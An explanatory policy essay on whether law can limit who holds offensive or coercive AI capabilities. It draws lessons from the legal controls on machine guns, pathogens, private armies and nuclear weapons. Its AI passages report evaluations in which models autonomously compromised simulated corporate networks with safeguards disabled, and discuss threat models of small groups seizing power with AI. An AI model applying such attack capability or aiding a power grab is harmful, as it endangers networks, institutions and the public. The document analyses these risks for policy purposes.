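# Whether law can limit who may hold offensive or coercive AI capabilities

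## What does it mean to limit by law who may hold a capability?

Legal systems control dangerous tools in two main ways. A use rule governs what people may do with a tool, whoever has it. For example, nobody may stab a neighbour, whether with a kitchen knife or a bayonet. A possession rule governs who may have the tool at all. In most countries, keeping a working machine gun without permission is a crime even if the owner never uses it. Possession rules also limit who may grow dangerous pathogens, buy wiretapping equipment or raise an army.

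The distinction now matters for artificial intelligence, because some AI models can break into computer networks without human help. Most countries already have a use rule for this, since hacking is a crime. It is much less clear whether law can also decide who may have a system that can hack, watch a whole population or direct weapons. Such systems give their holders two kinds of power. An offensive capability is the ability to damage, disable or break into what belongs to others, such as their computer networks or defences. A coercive capability is the ability to make people comply through force, surveillance or the threat of either.

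### Why lawmakers forbid having a thing

Use rules restrict people only when they do something harmful, which is a good reason to prefer them to possession rules, which also burden people who would never have hurt anyone. That burden is heaviest when a capability is dual-use, meaning it has both peaceful and harmful uses, because a ban also prevents the peaceful ones. To justify a possession rule, lawmakers therefore need some reason to think that punishment after the fact will fail.

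Much of that reason comes from the economics of accident law. *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) compares liability, where people pay for harm after they cause it, with regulation, where the state constrains them beforehand. The choice between them depends on four factors: who knows more about the risk, whether the person responsible could pay for the harm, whether that person would be sued at all, and what each system costs to run.

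The two middle factors matter most for dangerous tools. Suppose, for example, that a person owns $100,000 and does something with a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing $1 billion of damage. The expected cost to other people is $1 million (0.001 × $1 billion). But a court can take only what the person has, so the person's own expected loss is $100 (0.001 × $100,000). If victims can trace the culprit only one time in ten, that falls to $10. Liability therefore gives this person almost no reason to be careful. Prison helps somewhat, but sentences are limited too, and they reach only people the police can identify and arrest.

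The other factors often favour waiting. People usually know more about their own activities than an official does, and a licensing office costs money every year, whether or not anyone gets hurt. Shavell's companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1984), found that neither liability nor regulation alone reduces risk to the right level. Regulators lack knowledge, and liability is weaker when people who cause harm might escape suit or be unable to pay, so using both is generally best. Legal systems mostly use both. For example, countries that license guns also punish murder.

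Shavell was writing about accidents, and he counted speed limits and factory inspections as regulation, so his argument shows only that the state should sometimes act before harm occurs. Justifying a rule on possession takes two further considerations. The first is that when harm follows within minutes of the decision to cause it, officials' last practical chance to intervene is when the person acquires the means. The second is that possession can be proved and prevented in ways that intention cannot, since an inspector can find a machine gun and a dealer can refuse to sell one. Both considerations are stronger when the harm is deliberate, because a person who plans an attack also plans to avoid capture.

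A recent attack in Britain had some of these features. On 27 November 2026 the Department for Work and Pensions, the ministry that pays benefits and pensions, announced disruption to some of its online services, and later confirmed a cyber attack. According to IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears*, Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee three days later that AI tools appeared to have enabled it. The government has not disclosed who was responsible or which tools they used, and Burnham's statement is an early assessment, not a forensic finding. British law already forbids such an attack, but prosecutors need an identified defendant to enforce it.

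The same episode also shows how little a possession rule might achieve. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cyber defence agency, has recorded a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026. IBTimes UK also reports the agency as saying that the attackers exploited old weaknesses and that the tools did not let them do anything ordinary attackers could not. The attacks changed in speed, persistence and cost. If that is right, a law that kept AI away from these attackers would not have stopped them, though it would have had some value in making their attacks slower and more expensive.

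### The five parts of a possession rule

Every possession rule must specify five things: what it controls, who may hold it, which acts are forbidden to everyone else, who decides whether a person qualifies (the gatekeeper), and what happens to people who break the rule. Morphine, for example, is an excellent painkiller but also addictive and potentially deadly, and Britain controls it under the Misuse of Drugs Act 1971.

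The Act controls chemicals, which it lists by name. It also lists close chemical relatives, such as morphine's salts, so that a trivial change to the molecule does not put it outside the law. Any competent laboratory can test whether a powder contains a listed chemical.

The people permitted to hold morphine include doctors and pharmacists acting in the course of their work, and patients with a prescription. Most of them qualify by their role, so a doctor who wants morphine for recreational use has no more right to it than anyone else.

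Producing, supplying, importing and possessing morphine are separate offences because each covers different people. A law against selling alone would miss a chemist who made the drug at home and kept it. Access also needs its own rules. A nurse does not own the morphine in a locked cabinet, but anyone with the key can reach it, so hospitals control the keys.

The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, licenses manufacturers and wholesalers of controlled drugs, while individual doctors decide which patients get a prescription. The system depends on both making these decisions well. A careless or corrupt doctor can let drugs reach people the law meant to exclude, even if none are stolen.

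The penalty depends on the act. Unlawful possession of morphine carries up to seven years in prison, and supplying it carries up to life. For professionals, the loss of a licence may be the more effective threat, because it is quicker to impose and ends a career.

Morphine is an easy case because it is a physical substance, people use it up, and a patient who receives ten tablets cannot make more from them. AI models differ in all three respects.

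### The state's monopoly, and two opposite fears

Gatekeepers for weapons usually answer to the state, and the German sociologist Max Weber gave the classic explanation of why. In his 1919 lecture *Politics as a Vocation*, he defined the state as the human community that successfully claims a monopoly on the legitimate use of physical force within a territory. Robbers and private security guards also use force, but in Weber's view people outside the state have a right to use it only as far as the state allows, for example through a gun licence.

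Weber's definition describes modern states without showing that the arrangement is a good one. It also leaves open who controls the force inside the state, which could be a president, a parliament or a general. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, discusses this question in a footnote to *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*. It argues that companies, like governments, have needed large human bureaucracies that limited the person at the top, and that AI could remove that limit in both. Forethought considers the problem unique in government because governments are so large and hold a monopoly on legitimate violence.

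Possession rules respond to two opposing fears. One is that dangerous tools will spread so widely that any criminal or fanatic can do great damage. The other is that a few people will hold the tools and be able to dominate everyone else. Licensing of private firearms mostly addresses the first fear, while rules that divide control of an army among several offices address the second.

The attacks that the NCSC reports illustrate the fear that AI capabilities will spread, while Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) describes the fear that they will be concentrated, to the point where a small group could seize a state using AI systems in place of human supporters. The remedies for these two fears conflict. Shortening the list of permitted holders is the obvious way to limit spread, but Forethought recommends that developers share powerful capabilities with several independent parties so that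 no small group is the only one to have them.

### Which AI capabilities are at issue

Cyber attack is the clearest example of an offensive capability. An AI system finds a weakness in a computer network, gets in and takes control of machines or data. A defender can use the same skills to find the weakness first, so the capability is dual-use.

Mass surveillance is coercive. States have been able to collect enormous amounts of data for years, but people had to read it. AI can read it with much less human labor, and Forethought warns that this could let a government prosecute its political enemies on an unprecedented scale.

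Autonomous force means weapons, drones or robots that act without a human operator controlling each action. An officer who gives soldiers an unlawful order risks refusal, but might not face that risk with machines. Fully autonomous armies do not exist, but general-purpose models are already used in military work. Forethought cites reports that Claude, a model made by the American company Anthropic, assisted with targeting during the US military engagement with Iran.

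Persuasion is not coercive in the sense given above, because nobody has forced a voter who changes his mind after talking to a chatbot. But Forethought counts it among the capabilities that could help a small group take power, and a ruler who can persuade people on a large scale has less need to threaten them. It would be strange to license persuasion itself, since everyone is free to attempt it.

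Some of the best measurements are of cyber attack. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, builds simulated networks called "cyber ranges" for models to attack. In April 2026 AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish a range called "The Last Ones", a 32-step attack on a small corporate network without defences. AISI estimates that the attack would take humans 20 hours. The model finished it in 3 of 10 attempts, and a later version finished it in 6 of 10 in AISI's next round of tests.

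AISI then spent five months building a harder simulated network, Zero Energy, with the security firm SpecterOps, and the NCSC helped review its security design. It imitates a company that does sensitive research, with encrypted or signed internal traffic, software that watches each machine for intruders, and separate account systems for research, management and the rest of the firm. Unlike The Last Ones, it has no deliberately planted route to compromise. The models started without login credentials and had to recover the scrambled password of the administrator who controls the research machines.

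AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports that the two OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) puts the counts at 12 out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and its fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The models formed hypotheses, tested them with experiments, and built or repaired their own tools.

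The conditions favoured the attacker. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that nobody was watching the network or responding to alarms, one important Windows protection was switched off, and a mistake in the router's configuration let the models reach internal systems that they should have had to break into first. The network was also small, with no cloud services or real users. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* reports that Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy technology chief, said the results do not prove that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation. I think 23 successes on one network are good evidence that the models can reliably compromise that network, but much weaker evidence that they can compromise different ones.

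### What it means to hold an AI capability

AISI also disabled the models' cyber safeguards for the test. An ordinary OpenAI customer does not get the model without those safeguards. How much of a capability someone has therefore depends on how they hold the model, and there are at least four ways to hold it.

The most complete way to hold an AI capability is to have the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model, retrain it to remove its safeguards and pass it on, and nobody can recall the copy. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, so anyone can download them and become a holder. Haigh expects the capability seen in Zero Energy to reach such models during 2027, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*.

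Hosted access gives the user much less control. The model runs on the computers of its developer or a cloud provider, and the user sends requests and receives answers. The provider can still block a request, record it or close the account after granting access. It can also relax the safeguards for selected customers. However, the provider may not be able to see what a customer does. Forethought points out that government contracts often require the company to retain no data.

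The number of agents a holder can run in parallel also matters, an agent being an AI system that carries out a long task by itself. A rule that only separates people with access from people without it treats a student with one agent the same as a company with a million. At the median cost in AISI's test, a thousand runs of GPT-6.2 Astra would total about $168,000, which a modest criminal business could afford if it could get the model without safeguards. Forethought estimates that by 2030 AI companies could probably afford to run millions or even billions of copies of a human-level system, assuming that each copy needs no more computation than a human brain. That is a large assumption, but the legal difficulty exists at far smaller numbers.

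Finally, a developer can use its own model internally. A law that regulates only sales and transfers does not cover this. The developer has the weights, can switch off the safeguards and usually has the computing power to run many copies. It also has the model before its customers do. AISI, for example, tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, before OpenAI released it. Forethought worries that chief executives or officials could keep the best systems for themselves on grounds of security or productivity, and it recommends information security strong enough to withstand a company's own senior executives. To cover developers, a possession rule has to apply to making and running a model as well as transferring it.

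## How does law keep dangerous weapons from private people and companies?

Some laws on possessing physical weapons already cover making them as well as transferring them. Three American regimes, on machine guns, dangerous pathogens and private armed groups, have been in force long enough to have a track record. The rules on armed groups have roots in medieval England.

### Machine guns

Congress passed the National Firearms Act in 1934, after Prohibition gangs used machine guns and sawn-off shotguns against each other and the police. The Act left machine guns legal but required owners to register them, which made the guns easier to trace. It also taxed each transfer $200, about the price of a new Thompson submachine gun at the time. Machine guns still have to be registered, but Congress has never raised the tax on them, so inflation has removed most of its effect.

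A private buyer of a machine gun today must apply to the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF), which enforces federal gun law. The buyer submits fingerprints, a photograph and an address, and must pass a background check, according to a comment to ATF from three gun-control groups (Everytown, Brady and Giffords, 2026). ATF must approve the transfer before it happens, and a central registry records the gun and who has it. Manufacturers must register each new machine gun by the end of the next business day after they make it, so in principle every machine gun outside federal hands always has a record.

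In 1986 Congress froze the supply of machine guns available to private owners. Section 922(o) of the federal criminal code forbids any person to transfer or possess a machine gun. ATF's regulation applying the ban, *Transfer or possession of machine guns*, contains exceptions for federal, state and local government bodies and people acting under their authority, and for guns that somebody lawfully possessed before 19 May 1986. Civilians can still buy these older guns with ATF's approval, but because the supply cannot grow, they now sell for tens of thousands of dollars.

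Private people and companies have tried to use the government exception. In the Ninth Circuit's *USA v. Kittson* (2025), a man who had passed a machine gun to a federal agent argued that this was a legal transfer to the United States. The court upheld his conviction 2–1. In 2010 prosecutors alleged that the security contractor Blackwater had acquired automatic rifles in the name of a rural North Carolina sheriff's office but kept them in its own armoury. The company, by then renamed Academi, agreed in 2012 to pay $7.5 million to resolve this and other charges.

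ATF's *Firearms Commerce in the United States* (2025) counts 782,958 registered machine guns as of May 2024. These include guns that belong to police departments, manufacturers and dealers as well as private collectors. The report does not break the total down by owner, but official bodies presumably have nearly all of the 26,469 machine guns registered in the District of Columbia, because District law forbids residents to own them and no business there pays the federal tax required to trade in such weapons.

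Criminals seldom seem to use registered machine guns. The attorneys general of Illinois, Massachusetts and other states, in *Comments to Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026), note that ATF's main tables of 1.9 million crime guns traced between 2017 and 2021 have no category for machine guns. This is weak evidence, because an agency can omit a category for other reasons, and the attorneys general opposed the plan to loosen the rules. Their figures on machine guns that left lawful possession are more useful. Licensed gun businesses reported 59 stolen machine guns in those five years, out of 34,339 stolen firearms. Investigators also traced 208 machine guns recovered in crimes between 2019 and 2023 to law enforcement agencies.

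These numbers are small compared with a registry of several hundred thousand guns. Still, more crime guns came from police forces, which the 1986 freeze exempts, than thefts from businesses could account for, even allowing for the different years the figures cover. Price may also explain some of the good record, because a person who can spend $30,000 on an antique gun has little reason to use it in a robbery.

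The plan the attorneys general oppose concerns weapons that manufacturers make for the US military but cannot deliver, for example because the military rejects them. Manufacturers must now destroy or export these weapons unless ATF grants an individual exception. In July 2026 ATF proposed letting manufacturers register them within 15 days of learning that the contract no longer covers them. It estimated that makers of "destructive devices", which include grenades and rockets, would earn $611.3 million a year in profit from the sales. The attorneys general object that having to pay to destroy surplus weapons discourages manufacturers from producing them, and that letting manufacturers sell the surplus would give them a reason to produce more.

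The freeze has failed most clearly with conversion devices. These small parts turn a semi-automatic gun, which fires once per trigger pull, into one that fires for as long as the trigger is held. According to the Justice Department, the conversion takes seconds. The legal definition of a machine gun includes any part designed solely for this purpose, so possessing the device counts as possessing a machine gun even if it has not been installed.

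ATF's *Privately Made Firearms* reports that police recovered and traced 658 suspected devices in 2019, 148 in 2020 and 5,816 in 2023. ATF thinks part of this almost ninefold rise since 2019 comes from police learning to recognise the devices, so the real growth may be smaller. But it also believes police agencies have many homemade weapons that they never submitted for tracing.

A legal semi-automatic gun needs only one added part, a conversion device, to become an illegal machine gun. American manufacturers made 3.9 million pistols in 2023, nearly all of them semi-automatic, and a person with a 3D printer and the right file can make the device at home. In November 2021 agents searched a convicted felon's basement in Wisconsin and found 3D printers, design files, several conversion devices for AR-15 rifles and a working plastic pistol that did not set off an airport-standard metal detector.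 He was sentenced to 46 months in prison. Registration and background checks could not have stopped him, because he made the parts himself without needing anyone's approval.

### Dangerous pathogens

Pathogens are in some ways harder to control than guns, because a laboratory can grow more from a single vial and many occur in nature. American law was slow to restrict who could have them. In 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, a white supremacist in Ohio, ordered plague bacteria by mail from a culture collection. Having the bacteria was not a federal crime, so prosecutors charged him with fraud over false statements in his order. Congress responded in 1996 by requiring rules on transfers of dangerous agents, but the rules did not cover people who already had such agents and kept them.

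The anthrax letters of 2001 led to much stricter rules. Someone posted spores to news organisations and two US senators, killing five people and making 17 others ill. Congress created a new possession offence that October, and in 2002 it required everyone who had a listed biological agent to register.

Section 175b of the U.S. Code's *Crimes and Criminal Procedure* defines nine kinds of "restricted person", who face up to ten years in prison for possessing a listed agent. They include people with serious convictions, fugitives, unlawful drug users, people in the country illegally, anyone with a past commitment to a mental institution, and members of terrorist organisations. Most citizens of countries that the US government lists as sponsors of terrorism are also restricted, unless they are permanent residents. Anyone else who possesses a listed agent without registration faces up to five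 years. The ban on restricted persons does not apply to authorised activities of the US government.

Smallpox has a stricter rule. Nobody may make or keep the virus except under the authority of the health secretary, and the minimum sentence is 25 years. Like the British controls on morphine, the ban also covers closely related substances, including any derivative of the main smallpox virus that contains more than 85 percent of its gene sequence.

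A law that relies on a list also has to be kept up to date. Section 175b identifies the agents by referring to federal regulations, and Congress has had to change that reference several times, according to a 2019 report by the U.S. House of Representatives. After officials renumbered the regulations, the reference was wrong, and in 2018 a federal judge in Georgia dismissed a charge of possessing ricin, a lethal poison from castor beans, because of the error. Congress corrected the reference the following year.

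Laboratories and the FBI both screen the people who handle dangerous biological agents. Under the U.S. Code's *Enhanced control of dangerous biological agents and toxins*, a laboratory may give access only to people with a legitimate need to handle the agent, and must send their names to the government. FBI analysts then search electronic records for any of the nine disqualifying facts, and an approval lasts three years. The laboratory must also register with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention or the Department of Agriculture, describe its rooms and planned work, and pass an inspection before it receives the agent.

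The Federal Select Agent Program, which these two agencies run together, had 230 registered organisations and 8,902 approved people at the end of 2024. Its staff carried out 196 inspections that year. The FBI identified 18 restricted persons, about one for every 234 approvals. Seven were in the country illegally, six had serious convictions, and none was restricted because of terrorism. Four people appealed, and all lost.

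The programme received no reports of theft in 2024 and nine reports of losses. One organisation recovered the missing material, and the other eight losses resulted from poor record keeping, such as a scientist using up a sample without updating the inventory. The programme also received 273 reports of releases, which include needle injuries and spills. None of the releases made anyone ill.

This is a good record, but inventories are a poor way to detect the theft of something that grows, because a scientist could take a tiny sample, culture it elsewhere and leave the original vial in place. The register is also incomplete. Since 2003 officials have learned of at least 100 discoveries of listed agents in places not registered to hold them. In 2014 government scientists found smallpox vials from the 1950s in a storage room on the National Institutes of Health campus in Maryland.

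An authorised insider is the greater danger. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist who worked on anthrax vaccines at the US Army's laboratory at Fort Detrick, Maryland, sent the 2001 anthrax letters using spores derived from a flask he controlled. Ivins killed himself in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him, so the case never went to trial. In 2011 a National Research Council committee found that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the spores came from.

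Today's FBI records check would probably have approved Bruce Ivins, the Army scientist who the FBI concluded had mailed the 2001 anthrax letters. His job gave him a legitimate need for anthrax and he had no criminal record. He had a long psychiatric history, but the statute disqualifies people on mental health grounds only after a formal finding of incapacity or a commitment to an institution. The Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General found that the FBI checks applied a clear standard, which is easier to apply fairly and to appeal against. But a database search will not show that a scientist's behaviour has begun to frighten his colleagues. Since 2012, laboratories with the most dangerous agents, such as anthrax and Ebola, have therefore had to assess employees' suitability themselves and keep monitoring them. In 2024 this requirement applied to 119 organisations.

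### Private armies and hired guards

Laws against private armies restrict organised groups of people, whatever weapons they carry. Late medieval English lords kept retainers, followers who wore their lord's badge or uniform and fought for him in feuds and sometimes against the king. Between 1390 and 1504 Parliament repeatedly restricted the practice. A statute of 1468 allowed lords to retain only household servants, officials and legal advisers. Henry VII's statute of 1504 let the king license exceptions, because the Crown drew its own armies from the lords' retainers.

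The penalty for unlicensed retaining was £5 per man per month. In 1507 Lord Bergavenny admitted to keeping 471 men for 30 months, which produced a fine of £70,650 (471 × 30 × £5), far more than he could pay. Henry accepted a much smaller sum in instalments, which kept Bergavenny in his debt. Private armies eventually disappeared from England, but the statutes may not be the main reason. Kings enforced them mainly against lords they distrusted, and artillery and stronger central government would have weakened private retinues anyway.

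American states later passed laws with a similar purpose. In 1879 Illinois forbade any group other than the state militia and federal troops to form a military company, or to drill or parade with arms in a town, without the governor's licence. That September Herman Presser led about 400 armed members of a German-American workers' society through Chicago, and a court fined him $10. In *Presser v. Illinois* (1886) the Supreme Court upheld the conviction, holding that states may forbid private military organisations. The Court's modern gun-rights decisions have left that holding in place.

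More than half of the states now have a law like this, and about half also forbid paramilitary training intended for use in civil disorder. Militia members can keep their rifles, because the offence is acting together as a military unit. This makes the laws hard to enforce. A dozen people shooting at targets in a wood could be a gun club or a militia, and the only difference may be their plans. No agency keeps a register of militias, and prosecutions are rare, so there are no statistics like those for guns or laboratories.

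The laws work better when a group appears in public. Several armed groups attended the white supremacist rally in Charlottesville, Virginia, in 2017, and the city had plenty of film of people marching in formation with weapons. It sued the groups under state law. Some agreed to court orders that forbid them to return as armed units, and the court imposed similar orders on others that failed to respond.

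Companies could hire a force instead of organising one themselves. In July 1892 the Carnegie steel company sent about 300 guards from the Pinkerton detective agency to its plant at Homestead, Pennsylvania, where they fought a gun battle with locked-out workers. At least ten people died. Congress investigated, and in 1893 it passed the Anti-Pinkerton Act, which forbids the federal government to employ anyone who works for Pinkerton or a "similar organization".

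The Anti-Pinkerton Act bars only the federal government from hiring Pinkerton guards or those of "similar" companies, so it did not stop Carnegie from hiring Pinkerton guards again. In 1977 a federal appeals court narrowed the Act further, ruling that a company is "similar" only if it offers quasi-military forces for hire. Roughly 13,000 contract guards now protect federal buildings. The machine-gun freeze probably limits the power of private security companies more, since they cannot equip their staff with new automatic weapons unless a government body authorises it.

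### Which features made a limit hold

The strongest evidence suggests that these laws work better when the weapons are hard to make. The federal ban on devices that convert guns to automatic fire, the registry and the prison sentences stayed essentially the same between 2019 and 2023, but recoveries of the devices rose almost ninefold. Better police recognition explains some of the increase. Most of the rest is probably due to cheap manufacturing, which let people obtain automatic fire without a gunsmith or a factory. Nuclear weapons are much harder to make because they require enriched uranium or plutonium, and very few facilities can produce either.

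Pathogens are not scarce in the way nuclear materials are. American laboratories reported finding listed agents in patients, animals and other samples 1,484 times in 2024. The skill needed to turn bacteria into a weapon has so far provided some of the protection against biological weapons that scarce materials provide against nuclear ones. That protection may weaken. In 2017 Canadian researchers revealed that they had built horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from DNA ordered by post for about $100,000.

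The law is also easier to enforce when there are few legitimate holders. Because only 230 organisations are registered, inspectors can visit most of the country's laboratories regularly and know their staff by name. There are too many owners of semi-automatic pistols to supervise in this way. The number of manufacturers matters less as long as the government can identify them. More than 7,000 American businesses have paid the tax required to make machine guns, silencers and other registered weapons, and each could lose its licence if it breaks the rules.

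Officials can enforce a law more easily when they can see what it restricts. Bergavenny's men wore his badge because he wanted people to know whose they were, and Presser paraded through the middle of Chicago. A printed conversion device is harder to detect because it fits in a pocket. Listed pathogens are invisible to the naked eye, so the rules concentrate on things that inspectors can see, such as rooms, freezers and records.

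These controls work only if someone holds the gatekeeper to account. A laboratory that admits the wrong person can lose its registration, which gives it a reason to be careful. The North Carolina sheriff's office in the Blackwater case had no comparable reason, because the law treated it as a trusted holder and the rifles were useful to it. Limiting the number of holders cannot prevent every betrayal, but it gives investigators a small group to investigate first. Even so, the FBI needed almost seven years to identify Ivins as its suspect, although its search had led to a flask that at most a few hundred people could have reached.

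## How does law divide force among the parts of a government?

The federal machine-gun ban exempts government bodies, so limits on an army, a spy service or a tax agency must come from other laws. Some bar one part of the government from holding a kind of force that another part may hold. Others let an agency hold the force but give someone else control over the funding or over the order to use it.

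### Armies

The US Constitution lets Congress raise armies but forbids it to fund them for more than two years at a time. The idea came from England, where Parliament had usually renewed the army's legal basis every year since 1689, so that no king could keep an army without calling Parliament. Alexander Hamilton argued in *The Federalist* No. 26 that the American limit would make each new Congress debate in public whether to keep an army. The navy has no such limit, probably because ships are of little use for ruling a population.

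In 1904 the Justice Department concluded that the clause did not apply to weapons purchases, and Congress now usually gives the army three years to commit money for equipment. Soldiers' pay still depends on a new vote, normally every year.

The Constitution also forbids states to keep troops in peacetime unless Congress consents. Congress has consented to the National Guard, a force of mostly part-time soldiers in each state. The governor normally commands them, for example after a flood. But the president can call them into federal service under conditions that Congress has set, so a governor and a president can both claim the same soldiers.

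Once troops are under federal command, the Posse Comitatus Act of 1878 limits what they may do at home. The Act makes it a crime to use the army to enforce the law unless the Constitution or an Act of Congress expressly allows it, and Congress has since extended it to the other armed services. It does not apply to Guard troops under a governor's command. Its sponsors included southern Democrats who wanted to stop federal troops from protecting Black voters after the Civil War, though people now defend it as a protection for civil liberty.

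The largest exception is the Insurrection Act, a group of laws that Congress began passing in 1792. A president may use the military against an insurrection when a state asks for help. No request is needed when obstruction makes it impracticable to enforce federal law through the courts, or when a state fails to protect people's constitutional rights. Dwight Eisenhower relied on the Act in 1957 to send paratroopers to Little Rock, Arkansas, where the governor was keeping Black students out of a school. The president must first publicly order the crowd to disperse, but he does not need a vote in Congress, and the Act sets no time limit on the deployment. In *Martin v. Mott* (1827), the Supreme Court held that, under one of the early militia laws, the president alone decides whether the emergency exists.

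### Spies and police

When Congress created the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) in 1947, it gave the agency no police, subpoena or law-enforcement powers and no internal-security functions. Newspapers had attacked wartime plans for a central spy service as an American Gestapo. These limits did not apply to the FBI, which is both a police force and a domestic intelligence service.

Germany, which had lived under the real Gestapo, separated the two jobs more strictly. In April 1949 the Allied military governors told the assembly drafting the new constitution that the federal government could have an office to collect information about subversion if it had no police authority. The law that set up this office, the Federal Office for the Protection of the Constitution, bars it from having police powers or being attached to a police force. Its officers cannot arrest anyone or search a home. If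 they think a suspect is dangerous, they have to persuade the police to act, and the police must first meet their own legal standard.

Sharing data can undo the separation between police and intelligence services even if their legal powers stay the same. German intelligence officers may collect information on weaker suspicion than the police need, so a shared database could give the police information they had no right to collect themselves. In 2013 the Federal Constitutional Court allowed a joint counter-terrorism database to continue but ordered changes to it. The court also held that intelligence services may pass data to the police for operational use only in exceptional cases.

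The rule separating police from intelligence offices may also have contributed to deaths. Between 2000 and 2007 a neo-Nazi group, the National Socialist Underground, murdered ten people while police and intelligence offices failed to share what they knew. It is hard to say how much the separation was to blame, because the police also spent years wrongly suspecting the victims' relatives and associates.

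### Nuclear weapons

In 1945 the US Army's Manhattan Project held every American atomic bomb and the factories that made them. The War Department supported a bill that would have let serving officers help run whatever body took them over. Many of the project's scientists objected, and some founded the Federation of American Scientists. According to Forethought, the federation supported a rival bill by Senator Brien McMahon. President Harry Truman signed McMahon's bill as the Atomic Energy Act in August 1946.

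The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 restricted the military's possession of atomic weapons. It created the Atomic Energy Commission, whose five civilian members the president appointed with the Senate's consent. The commission became the owner of all fissionable material, the uranium and plutonium that can sustain a nuclear chain reaction, and of nearly all the plants that produced it. Nobody else, including the army, could build a bomb without permission. On the last night of 1946, the commission took over the Manhattan Project's laboratories, factories and weapons. The armed forces kept a committee that had a right to be consulted. But the president could order the commission to deliver weapons to the armed forces whenever he thought national defence required it.

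At first, civilian custody was a physical barrier. Early bombs had a removable nuclear core, which the commission's staff stored separately, so an air force crew could not use a bomb until civilians handed over the core. In July 1948, during the Soviet blockade of Berlin, Defense Secretary James Forrestal asked Truman to transfer the weapons to the military. The military argued that a handover in an emergency would waste time, and that the people who might have to use a weapon should know how to look after it. Truman refused, and Forrestal wrote in his diary that the president did not want "some dashing lieutenant colonel" deciding when to drop one.

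The Korean War changed Truman's mind. In 1950 he let the air force store bombs without their cores at overseas bases, and in April 1951 he gave it nine complete weapons. The following year he agreed that the military should hold the weapons stored abroad and some of those at home. Eisenhower transferred many more because his advisers feared that a surprise attack would destroy a few central depots. Newer designs also sealed the core inside the bomb, so civilians could no longer hold it separately. In 1967 Lyndon Johnson transferred the finished weapons that the commission still held.

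None of this required Congress to repeal civilian custody, because each president used the power to order deliveries, which the Act of 1954 kept when it replaced McMahon's law. There is no sign that an officer tried to use a bomb without authority in those years, so it is unclear whether civilian custody prevented anything.

As the military took possession of nuclear weapons, officials looked for another way to control their use. In 1960 members of Congress visited NATO bases in Europe and found American bombs loaded on allied aircraft, in one case with a single American sentry on guard. In 1962 President Kennedy ordered locks for the weapons in Europe. These locks, called permissive action links, prevent a crew from detonating a bomb without a code that somebody else holds. Civilians still make the weapons, through an agency in the Department of Energy.

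### Armed civilian agencies

About 120,000 US federal officers outside the military could carry guns and make arrests, according to a Justice Department count published in 2012. Most worked for the departments of Justice and Homeland Security, but the Internal Revenue Service and the Environmental Protection Agency also have armed investigators.

A memo in the Reagan Library describes an attempt in the 1980s to limit the number of federal agencies with police powers. The proposed guidelines would have committed the administration to refuse these powers to agencies outside the Justice and Treasury departments. An agency could get an exception only if it needed the powers for an essential function, no other agency could meet the need, and it had adequate internal safeguards.

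Congress later wrote a similar test into the law on inspectors general, the independent officials who investigate fraud and waste inside federal agencies. The Justice Department used to give many of their investigators police powers by deputising them as special US marshals. For many offices, the Homeland Security Act of 2002 replaced this arrangement with statutory powers. The Congressional Research Service's *Offices of Inspectors General and Law Enforcement Authority* (2014) lists three routes to police powers. The statute gives them automatically to the inspectors general of 25 named bodies. The attorney general can approve others that pass the test, and had approved ten by 2014. Five more had powers under separate laws.

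Regulators' own investigators also rely on separate laws. In 1988, for example, Congress authorised the Environmental Protection Agency's criminal investigators to carry guns and make arrests.

It is less clear whether inspectors general need guns. The inspector general's office at the Department of Agriculture told the Congressional Research Service that its agents work undercover and investigate bribery, smuggling and threats of violence against staff. In 2008, however, nobody assaulted or injured any of the 3,501 armed agents in inspector general offices. One year of figures cannot show whether the work is fairly safe in itself or whether the guns and training made it safer.

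*Federal Law Enforcement* (2018), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, covers purchases by 20 civilian agencies over the financial years 2010 to 2017. The agencies spent $1.14 billion on tactical equipment, such as aircraft, night-vision devices and armoured vehicles, $325.9 million on ammunition and $38.8 million on guns. Four agencies' purchases of crewed aircraft made up about two-thirds of the spending on tactical equipment. The dollar figures are minimums, because some agencies could not retrieve all their records. They also exclude local police, who get some of their military equipment from federal surplus.

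GAO also counted the stocks of several smaller forces in late 2017:

| Force | Armed officers | Handguns | Rifles and shotguns | Fully automatic guns | Rounds of ammunition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal Revenue Service, criminal investigators | 2,148 | 3,286 | 1,160 | 15 | 5,047,300 |
| Department of Health and Human Services, inspector general | 444 | 1,073 | 3 | 194 | 929,461 |
| Environmental Protection Agency, criminal investigators | 157 | 377 | 223 | 0 | 366,493 |
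| Environmental Protection Agency, inspector general | 48 | 231 | 26 | 0 | 131,999 |

Five million rounds comes to about 2,350 per tax investigator. Routine needs help explain that number, since officers fire a lot of ammunition in training and regular shooting tests, and deliveries can take up to a year. The health department's 194 automatic weapons are harder to explain this way. They are legal because the government exception covers health inspectors as well as soldiers.

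Some of this stock was no longer needed. The environmental inspector general had four silencers and nearly five pistols per agent, and began giving the silencers away during the audit. GAO found no lost or stolen guns in the offices it studied, although one manager had certified that his office held ten firearms that had left it 11 months earlier. At a tax computing centre in West Virginia, every police officer had access to guns that the written policy reserved for two people, and the office responded by changing the policy.

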